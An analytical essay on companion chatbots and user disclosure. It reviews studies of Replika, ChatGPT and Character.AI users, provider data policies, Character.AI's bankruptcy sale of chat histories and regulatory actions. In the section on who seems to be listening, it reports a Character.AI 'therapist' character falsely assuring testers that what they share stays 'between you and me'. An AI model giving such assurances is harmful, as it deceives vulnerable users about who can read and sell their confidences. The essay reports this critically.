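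Participants took these precautions mostly to guard against the company. One said the company caused more privacy concerns than the technology did. Others had read the privacy rules before they started, trusted the provider to use their data wisely, or thought their data too unimportant to worry about. Chiu and Foote describe users as acutely aware that a corporation takes in what they say, but the quotations better fit their other finding, that most participants did not express strong ongoing concern.

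Several participants worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much. A companion chatbot that loses its record of a user can no longer draw on their past conversations, and one participant dreaded this because they enjoyed the conversations so much. A notice that the company stores every message might reassure such a user. Researchers who test reminders that a company runs the chatbot should therefore consider that some people may disclose more after reading one.

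### Two names for the split

Chiu and Foote explain what they heard using communication scholar Sandra Petronio's Communication Privacy Management theory. In this theory, people regard private information as their own. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner, and the two are supposed to agree on who else may know. If the woman with the gambling debt told a friend, she could ask the friend not to tell her husband, and could change that rule later.

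Chiu and Foote use the term "simulated co-ownership" for what happens when people apply this way of thinking to a companion. The companion replies as if it shares the secret, but it cannot negotiate a rule about the secret or keep the secret from the company. One participant described the information as shared between the user, Replika and the company. Another said the companion was free to share her own experiences "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with".

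"Vertical resignation" describes users' expectation that they will lose control of a message once they send it, because the company can store, analyse and reuse it on terms they cannot change. One participant thought the app probably had a delete button but was sure the provider would keep a copy. People who think this way have to protect themselves before they send a message, by leaving things out or using a false name.

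Both terms describe something recognisable in the interviews, but neither is a measurement. Only a few participants spoke of the companion as a co-owner, and most did not regard it as a conscious being. Resignation can make people more careful or less. Someone who expects never to get a secret back may decide not to tell it, while someone who thinks the company already knows everything may stop being careful. Chiu and Foote describe both responses. They also describe users who choose not to think about the company because constant caution would spoil the conversation.

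In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed a woman whose Replika had described sexualised violence during roleplay, giving her nightmares for days. She separated the companion from the company, blaming the programming and the app around the companion but not the companion itself. If other users reason as she did, bad news about a company could damage its reputation without making people more guarded with its companion.

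### Feelings without names

Chiu and Foote's interviews suggest that relational framing may change the kind of information people disclose more than the amount. People have a reason to tell a companion chatbot about their feelings but little reason to give it their legal name or address, and the company behind it gives them a reason to withhold those details. If both factors affect disclosure, people will tell a companion more about their feelings but the same or less about who they are.

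Suppose the woman tells her companion chatbot, under a false name, that she has a gambling debt and lies awake over it. She then asks an assistant to write to the lender, and gives it her real name, her address, the debt and the amount. A researcher counting personal items would find two in the first conversation and four in the second, though most people would call the first more intimate.

But people who use general assistants also separate identifying details from other personal information. *'AI is from the devil.'* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people about services such as ChatGPT and found that users rarely shared personal identifiers or account credentials, but often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions. This is close to what Chiu and Foote's participants said they did, so the pattern also occurs without a companion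 chatbot.

People may therefore withhold their names while discussing private matters with chatbots in general. To show that framing changes the kind of information people disclose, researchers would have to find a different mix under the two labels. Chiu and Foote provide part of this evidence, since their participants said they expressed emotion more freely with companions. They do not report whether the same people gave ChatGPT more identifying details.

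### What users know and fear

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), surveyed 267 American chatbot users about privacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents averaged 2.4 for reviewing privacy policies and 2.3 for feeling well informed before they started using a chatbot. Their confidence that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly averaged 2.0. About 61 per cent said they were uncomfortable sharing personal information with chatbots, and about 20 per cent said they were comfortable.

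The researchers also gave people two lists and asked which items they were most hesitant to share.

| Information | Share of people hesitant to give it |
|---|---|
| Credit card number | 94.8% |
| Social Security number | 91.4% |
| Phone number | 82.8% |
| Medical information | 70.0% |
| Favourite family member | 35.3% |
| Income | 28.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 18.7% |
| Favourite snack | 5.3% |

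Gumusel and colleagues present the figure for family members as the share of people willing to disclose information about them. But they asked about hesitation, so the figure more likely means that people guarded information about those close to them more than their taste in snacks. One of Chiu and Foote's participants had a rule never to tell the companion anything about another person that would be upsetting to say to that person's face. People confiding in a companion often have to talk about someone else, and they may withhold some things for that person's sake.

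The finding that 70 per cent hesitated over medical information seems to conflict with Zufferey and colleagues' finding that users often shared health data. The two surveys used different samples and wording. Someone might refuse to upload a medical record but readily ask about a sore knee, or might hesitate and then ask anyway because they need the answer.

Neither survey was designed to compare companions with assistants, and neither sample represents chatbot users as a whole. Gumusel and colleagues recruited through social media and their own contacts, and more than four in five of their respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. Still, both surveys are evidence against the idea that people confide because they think nobody is collecting the information. Half of the users in Zufferey and colleagues' survey said they were willing to stop using these services for privacy reasons, such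 as a data leak, but were still using them.

People who express distrust in a survey may still not think about the company while they are chatting. Among Gumusel and colleagues' respondents, 41 per cent said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat. Even people who do this may think about the company only after they have finished confiding.

### Heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT

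Manoli and colleagues surveyed 103 users of Replika, which is sold as a companion, and 101 users of ChatGPT, which is sold mainly for getting work done. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Each person ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play, with 1 as the most important. The table gives the average ranks for five of the roles.

| Role | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
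|---|---|---|
| Friend | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Partner | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Therapist | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Adviser | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Assistant | 7.0 | 2.8 |

Users mostly saw the products as the companies advertised them, but the two groups differed less on the roles of therapist and adviser, both of which involve hearing about someone's problems. Manoli and colleagues found a similar overlap when they interviewed fifteen users of each product. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted companionship, and thirteen of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted a tool or assistant. But about a third of the ChatGPT users used it for emotional support, and about half of the Replika users used it for practical tasks such as help with writing.

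One man began confiding in ChatGPT after he moved to a new city and felt isolated. Another first asked it for medical advice about his son's chronic condition and later began confiding in it. In both cases, a change in the man's life led him to confide in ChatGPT, even though it was not labeled a companion. Other users resisted confiding in it, either because it could not return their feelings or because they feared becoming dependent on it.

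Manoli and colleagues asked interviewees about self-disclosure but did not report a measure of it, so their study cannot show which group disclosed more. Their survey did measure trust. Replika users scored more than a standard deviation higher on affective trust, which includes relying on the chatbot for support. Using Replika may have raised their affective trust, or that trust may have led them to choose Replika. The two groups scored almost the same on cognitive trust, which concerns how well the chatbot performs. Similarly, the companion video in Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments did not increase trust in the models' output.

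One woman in the study had created two Replikas, one as a friend and the other as a mentor to help with her personal goals. This was something like a controlled comparison, since the user, the app and the company were the same for both. She asked the mentor for advice about her relationship with the friend, so she must have told the mentor some intimate things too. Her case doesn't show which one she told more, but it suggests a practical design in which researchers ask many people to set up two such characters with the same manner and let them decide what to tell each one.

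### Reading the conversations

Chat logs record what people disclose, so researchers don't have to ask them to remember or predict it. An early study, *“It’s a Fair Game”, or Is It?* (2023), combined an analysis of sensitive disclosures in real ChatGPT conversations with interviews of 19 chatbot users. The users constantly had to trade privacy against usefulness and convenience. According to Gumusel and colleagues, the study's thematic analysis of the logs, which sorted the disclosures into patterns, revealed how little users understood about the privacy implications.

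The study's picture of how people use ChatGPT is now mostly of historical interest, but users still face the trade-off it describes. Someone who wants help with a CV has to supply an employment history, and someone who wants a contract explained may paste in the names of everyone who signed it. Logs of a general assistant can therefore contain a lot of personal information that people shared to get a task done rather than to confide in the chatbot.

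The most detailed study of a companion platform's logs is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *The Rise of AI Companions*. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to characters created by themselves or other users. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

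The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, as Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) confirms. The supplement to the published paper, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), describes the same 237 donors. The versions are a single body of evidence, not a finding and its replication.

One of the two ways Zhang and colleagues measured disclosure was a survey. People rated seven statements from 1 to 7, such as that they felt less embarrassed sharing personal information with a character chatbot. The averages for the seven statements ranged from 4.5 to 5.5, so people tended to agree. But the statements include no point of comparison, and most respondents probably compared the chatbot with other people. A user could therefore agree with all seven and feel just as unembarrassed with an ordinary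 assistant chatbot.

The researchers had a language model sort messages from the donated chats into high, low and no self-disclosure. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 92 per cent of the time on average. High-disclosure conversations were mostly about emotional distress (60.8 per cent), while some concerned suicidal thoughts (18.0 per cent) or substance use (17.5 per cent). Low-disclosure conversations covered topics such as philosophical views (26.2 per cent) and difficulties with learning (12.9 per cent).

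That contrast results partly from the method, because the model was instructed to label a message as high if it was sensitive or vulnerable. The percentages are more useful for describing what users confide. Some of it was very serious, as when one user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent.

The instructions also put personal details such as age, location and gender in the high category, so a message that gives the user's home town would get the same label as one about suicidal thoughts. This makes it hard to test the idea that companions draw out feelings but not identifying details. Other researchers could recode the same messages with separate categories for the two.

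Roleplay is a further difficulty, because a user who plays a grieving prince is not necessarily grieving, though people can also express real troubles through a character. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate roleplay in 68.0 per cent of the donated sessions. The instructions restricted the label to the user's own experiences but did not list lines spoken in character among the exclusions. Human annotators would often have had no way to tell whether such lines described the user's own experiences either, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that it labelled them correctly.

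According to the supplement, people who donated chats scored higher on willingness to disclose than people who did not, which would make the logs more revealing than average. However, donors could choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages first, which would make the logs less revealing, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

Even with perfect coding of these chats, the study could not measure the effect of framing, because it had no assistant chatbot for comparison. Only 11.8 per cent of the Character.AI users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51.0 per cent described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner".

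### Who chooses a companion app

If researchers obtained logs from a companion app and an assistant, coded them in the same way and found more disclosure on the companion app, the difference might come from who uses each one. People who are lonely, or who readily confide in anyone, may be more likely to download a companion app, and they might have told an assistant just as much.

Let C stand for the people who use the companion app and A for the people who use the assistant. The gap between the logs is

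D<sub>C</sub>(companion) − D<sub>A</sub>(assistant),

where D is average disclosure. Adding and subtracting D<sub>C</sub>(assistant), which is what the companion's users would have told the assistant, splits the gap into two parts:

[D<sub>C</sub>(companion) − D<sub>C</sub>(assistant)] + [D<sub>C</sub>(assistant) − D<sub>A</sub>(assistant)].

The first part is the companion product's effect on its users. This includes the effect of the label, but also of the product's warmth, memory and anything else that differs from the assistant. The second part is self-selection, the difference that would remain if everyone used the assistant. Researchers cannot separate the two using the logs alone, because the logs don't record what the companion's users would have told an assistant.

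Self-selection could produce a sizeable gap by itself. Suppose confiding people tell any chatbot 8 personal items and reserved people tell it 3. If 70 per cent of the companion's users are confiding and 30 per cent of the assistant's are, the companion's users would average 6.5 items and the assistant's 4.5. The logs would show a gap of two items even though neither product affected what anyone disclosed.

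Some evidence suggests that different people choose different products. Manoli and colleagues stress that their two groups were similar in most personality traits, but the Replika users reported more depression, were more open to new experience, had less education and lower incomes, and were on average about seven years older. They also reported more loneliness, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Several of the Replika users interviewed had turned to it during a divorce or while a disability kept them at home.

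Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used chatbots mainly for companionship, and were also more willing to disclose to chatbots. Self-selection would produce this pattern, but the association between network size and willingness to disclose is small. Users whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller scored only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on willingness to disclose. Network size, gender, age and relationship status together accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in that score.

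Differences in social networks alone are therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between two apps. A general willingness to confide might explain much more, but none of these studies measured it before people chose a product. The desire for companionship may matter too, as it did in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial.

Researchers could adjust for loneliness, but they would need to measure it early. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness appeared to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier. If so, a survey of people who have used a companion chatbot for a year would measure both the loneliness that led them to the chatbot and any loneliness it added. Adjusting for the total could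 remove part of the chatbot's effect.

Chiu and Foote interviewed active and highly engaged users, and acknowledge that they missed people who had given up companions over privacy. Most surveys of users and most donated logs would also miss anyone who found a companion creepy and deleted it on the first evening. Interviews with people who stayed will therefore tend to overstate how readily newcomers confide in companions.

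Many of Chiu and Foote's participants had used both a companion chatbot and ChatGPT, so their loneliness or openness can't explain why they were franker with one than the other. But they did not discuss the same subjects with both. They said they used general chatbots mostly to achieve some goal, and someone who discusses spreadsheets with ChatGPT and her marriage with Replika will disclose more to Replika regardless of how the two chatbots are labeled.

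The label may lead her to divide the subjects this way, which would make the division part of the framing effect. She may also have downloaded Replika because she already wanted to talk about her marriage. To find out, researchers could recruit people who use only an assistant, offer a companion to a randomly chosen half of them, and track what everyone tells both products. If those offered the companion told the assistant less than the others did but disclosed no more in total, the companion would only have shifted disclosures from one product to the other. If they disclosed more in total, the companion would have led them to share things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, though its label might be only part of the reason.

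## What providers receive and what regulators have found

Most of the evidence about real companion users comes from Replika and Character.AI. The companies behind both publish what they do with users' conversations, and one of them is now in bankruptcy and selling its business, including the chat histories. These records show what happens to conversations after users send them, but not whether the word "companion" makes anyone say more.

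### What Replika's maker keeps

According to Replika's *Privacy Policy*, Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, stores the messages users send and receive, along with any photos, videos and voice messages. While an account is open, Luka keeps text for 24 months and the other formats for 12. It keeps the companion's memories and diary for as long as the account exists, and deletes them within 60 days after the account closes. If the woman with the gambling debt told a Replika about it, Luka would delete her message after two years, but a memory of it could last as long as her account.

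Luka promises never to use the content of conversations for advertising, but it gives Meta and Google details such as which pages people visit, when they sign up and how much they pay, with a scrambled identifier that links these events to one person. Luka needs users' consent for this in Europe, while users in American states with privacy laws have to opt out. Meta or Google could therefore learn that someone pays for a companion without learning what they tell it.

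Automated systems check conversations for signs of serious harm, such as a crisis, and Luka allows for human review where necessary. Luka also sends parts of conversations to outside companies whose AI models generate replies. It first takes steps to remove identifying details, and it bars the companies by contract from training on the text. Luka itself anonymises small portions of messages and uses them to train its safety algorithms and improve the chatbot.

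These practices have changed over the years, and not always in the same direction. A copy of Replika's early terms on civile.it (2023) lists training Replika's models among the uses of text messages, without mentioning small anonymised portions. But an older review, Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, records a promise that humans could not see conversations, which is inconsistent with human review. Users who dislike a change can delete their account, but this also deletes everything the companion remembers about them.

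### An invitation and an instruction

Luka, the company behind Replika, markets it on the App Store as a companion for talking about "the thing you can't stop thinking about at 2am". In its privacy policy, Luka tells users not to share information about their health, sex life, religion or political opinions, but acknowledges that talking to a companion may lead them to share such things "incidentally". Where the law requires explicit consent, Luka treats users as having given it if they continue after seeing this notice.

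The policy also forbids users to provide personal data about anyone else. Users who do so anyway must tell Luka immediately and make sure the other person gets notice of the policy. The woman could hardly explain the debt she is hiding from her husband without mentioning him. Taken literally, the rule would then require her to make sure he received Replika's privacy notice.

The store page also describes conversations as "private and not shared with any third parties", which an ordinary reader would probably take to mean that nobody outside the company gets the text. Luka could argue that the outside model companies are contractors, which European data law does not count as third parties if they only follow instructions. But Luka itself calls them "third-party AI model providers" in its policy.

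### The label is a poor guide to the policy

Character.AI's terms look looser than Replika's. According to an automated assessment by terms.law (2026), the policy in force since 1 July 2026 lets the company use chats and voice recordings to train its models, tailor advertising and draw inferences about users, with no training opt-out that applies everywhere. The training clause, which ConductAtlas quotes, covers existing and new models. A character shared with others can stay active after its creator deletes their account.

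General assistants are not clearly more private than companions. Six leading developers appear to train on users' chats by default, and some keep the chats indefinitely. Axios reported that Meta can use conversations with its assistant to personalise advertising, except on certain sensitive topics. Luka rules out using conversations with its companion for advertising. Someone who chose an assistant over a companion purely to keep a confession away from advertisers could therefore end up worse off. Users can learn very little from the companion label about what happens to their data.

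### Chat histories in a bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data with its other assets. A coalition of 42 attorneys general disagreed. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cited a line in the same policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

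The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists and physicians. The chats came with profiles, IP addresses and, for some users, risk scores the company assigned. Some of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed relied on a false name for protection, but an IP address can help connect that name to a household.

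The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character Technologies picked it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that its contract depended on a court order moving the chats without asking users for consent again. The attorneys general objected that the deal did not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general had said by the end of November that the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

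Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The accounts and data of users under 18 are now excluded from the sale. The court is due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The bid works out at less than two dollars for each adult American account and also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, so an average user's disclosures seem to have little market value.

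The company disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. That is partly fair, because a new owner can't preserve a companion's memory without the record, and some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees worried more about losing their conversations than about who held them. But the transfer also gives everything these users told the old company to one they never chose. Replika's users could face something similar, since Luka reserves the right to share data with a buyer, including in a bankruptcy.

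### The Italian case and the American inquiry

Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on Replika in February 2023. It issued its formal decision on 10 April 2025 and announced a €5 million fine on 19 May in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI*. The authority found that Luka, the company behind Replika, had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data at the time of the block, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way of checking users' ages, and the authority considered the checks Luka introduced later still deficient.

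The authority ordered Luka to comply with the law and opened a separate inquiry into how it had trained the model behind Replika. A note on the press release refers to a pending appeal against the decision. Luka's current policy gives a legal basis for each use of data, which formally addresses at least one of the failings.

In its press release, the authority noted that users could make their Replika a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. But *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, lists breaches of general rules on lawfulness, transparency, collecting no more data than necessary and building in data protection from the start. An assistant with the same gaps in its paperwork would have broken the same rules. The decision is a good sign that Replika's maker mishandled its duties, but it gives no evidence that the companion role led users to disclose more.

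In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to order seven companies to supply information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The resolution authorizing the orders also covers what companies tell users about collecting and handling data.

The FTC's inquiry is a study and has so far made no findings against any company. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish the report in 2027, though such studies usually take about five years. He wanted to learn what consumers expect of chatbots so that the agency could judge whether companies' claims were false. If the companies have run internal tests of how changing a chatbot's introduction affects what users disclose, an order like this might be the only way for outsiders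 to see the results. No public information indicates that the companies have run such tests or that the FTC has asked about them.

### Laws about companions and laws about data

State legislators have moved faster than the FTC. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) identifies laws in California, New York and Connecticut as the ones limiting what companion companies can do. California's law, SB 243, lets people who have been harmed sue without waiting for a regulator to act. MLex counted at least seven states with specific restrictions on how chatbots deal with minors.

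Almost all of this concerns either safety or making sure people know they are talking to a machine. California and New York both require companion providers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both also require notices that the companion is not human, though in different circumstances.

| Rule or case | What the provider does with conversations | Safety and minors | Notice that it is an AI |
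|---|---|---|---|
| Italian decision on Replika | Legal basis and privacy policy | Age checks | Not addressed |
| FTC inquiry | Asks for information | Asks for information | Asks what users are told |
| California's SB 243 | No general limits | Yes | Yes |
| New York's companion law | No general limits | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot notice in the EU's AI Act | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |

Limits on how providers handle user data come mainly from general privacy laws, such as the European rules Luka broke and the state laws that let Americans opt out of certain kinds of sharing. These laws apply to both companion chatbots and assistants. Laws written specifically for companion chatbots mostly don't regulate data.

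Most companion users already know that the chatbot is an AI, so a notice saying so gives them no new information, and it doesn't mention the company. Gratch and colleagues' results suggest that the notice could make some people franker, while Kleinert and colleagues' suggest that it could shorten their answers. Nobody knows how these notices affect disclosure. That is not a serious criticism of them, because legislators were mainly worried about users coming to harm, but it would be a mistake to count these laws as privacy protection.

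### Who seems to be listening

Critics of humanlike machines use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for human features that mislead people about what a machine is doing. The usual example is a robot that closes its eyes while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps recording. Closed eyes normally mean that a person isn't looking, so someone might undress in front of the robot, believing that it can't see them.

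A companion chatbot could mislead users in the same way about who is listening. The user seems to be talking only to a partner who feels close and has no connection to anyone they know, but the text goes to a company, its contractors and perhaps one day a buyer. Occasionally a chatbot falsely says that the conversation is private. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

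Register and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from older surveillance tools, such as security cameras and web trackers, which record people whether or not they cooperate. An AI agent can get people to volunteer information through "quasi-social mechanisms", such as rapport and the habit of sharing something personal in return. They also distinguish weak access, in which a system acquires information, from strong access, in which someone understands it. They leave open whether chatbots understand anything. If chatbots don't, a stored chat involves only weak access until a reviewer reads it. The user may have felt understood by a friend when the chat was only being stored, and may never learn that a stranger later read it.

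They also draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the rules of the setting it came from. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Similarly, a friend who is told a secret is expected to keep it. If users reasonably expect a similar rule to apply to a companion chatbot, the provider breaks it by selling their chats, even though they shared everything voluntarily.

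Much of this argument holds even if relational framing has no extra effect on disclosure. Suppose the woman would have told an equally warm assistant about her debt in the same words. The provider still holds the confession and can pass it on, and a promise that it stays "between you and me" is still false. She may also have been misled about how confidential the conversation was, because people can expect more discretion from a companion than from an assistant even if they tell it no more. That last claim needs evidence about what users expect, which measures of how much they disclose don't provide.

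The charge that the companion label extracts information the company would not otherwise have got depends on the label increasing disclosure. Without that effect, the label could be deceptive and still collect nothing extra. The case for stricter data rules on companions alone also relies heavily on the effect. Reinecke, Earp and colleagues write in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025) that if studies show that people overshare with an AI they see as a friend rather than, say, a colleague, organisations might need stronger data protection or user education. Experiments that changed the stated relationship have not yet established that people do. Register and colleagues' mechanisms don't settle the question either, since a warm assistant can also build rapport and return confidences.

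Most of those interviewed knew a company was involved, and many took precautions, but that doesn't mean they knew the company might sell their chats in a bankruptcy. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, quotes Colorado's attorney general as saying that the people who confided in Character.AI "never imagined" an auction. He is a party to the dispute and was making an accusation, so his statement is poor evidence of what users imagined, though probably few had read that far into the policy. Register and colleagues also describe privacy fatigue, in which people overwhelmed by managing their privacy lower their guard, so even users who know the facts may be unable to act on them.

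The stronger half of the reply is that people benefit from confiding. Register and colleagues cite studies in which sharing things with AI agents improved people's mood, much as sharing with human companions does. Someone who can't tell anybody about a debt may sleep better after telling a chatbot, and may think that worth having Luka keep the information for two years. Register and colleagues don't judge whether AI agents are good or bad overall, and these benefits are one reason to be careful about doing so.

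But if labeling a chatbot a companion doesn't change what people disclose, defenders of companions can't credit the label with confessions people would have made to an assistant anyway. They could still argue that confiding in a companion feels better, but that would need its own evidence. Defenders who say the companion role helps people unburden themselves when they otherwise would not are agreeing with critics that the role increases disclosure, and disagreeing about whether that is bad.

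American consumer law treats explicit and implied promises differently. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC presumes that express claims matter. That presumption would cover a statement on a store page that conversations are not shared. It probably would not cover the word "companion" unless someone showed that the company meant it as a promise of discretion. Without that evidence, a case based on the word alone would have to show that it is likely to affect what people do.
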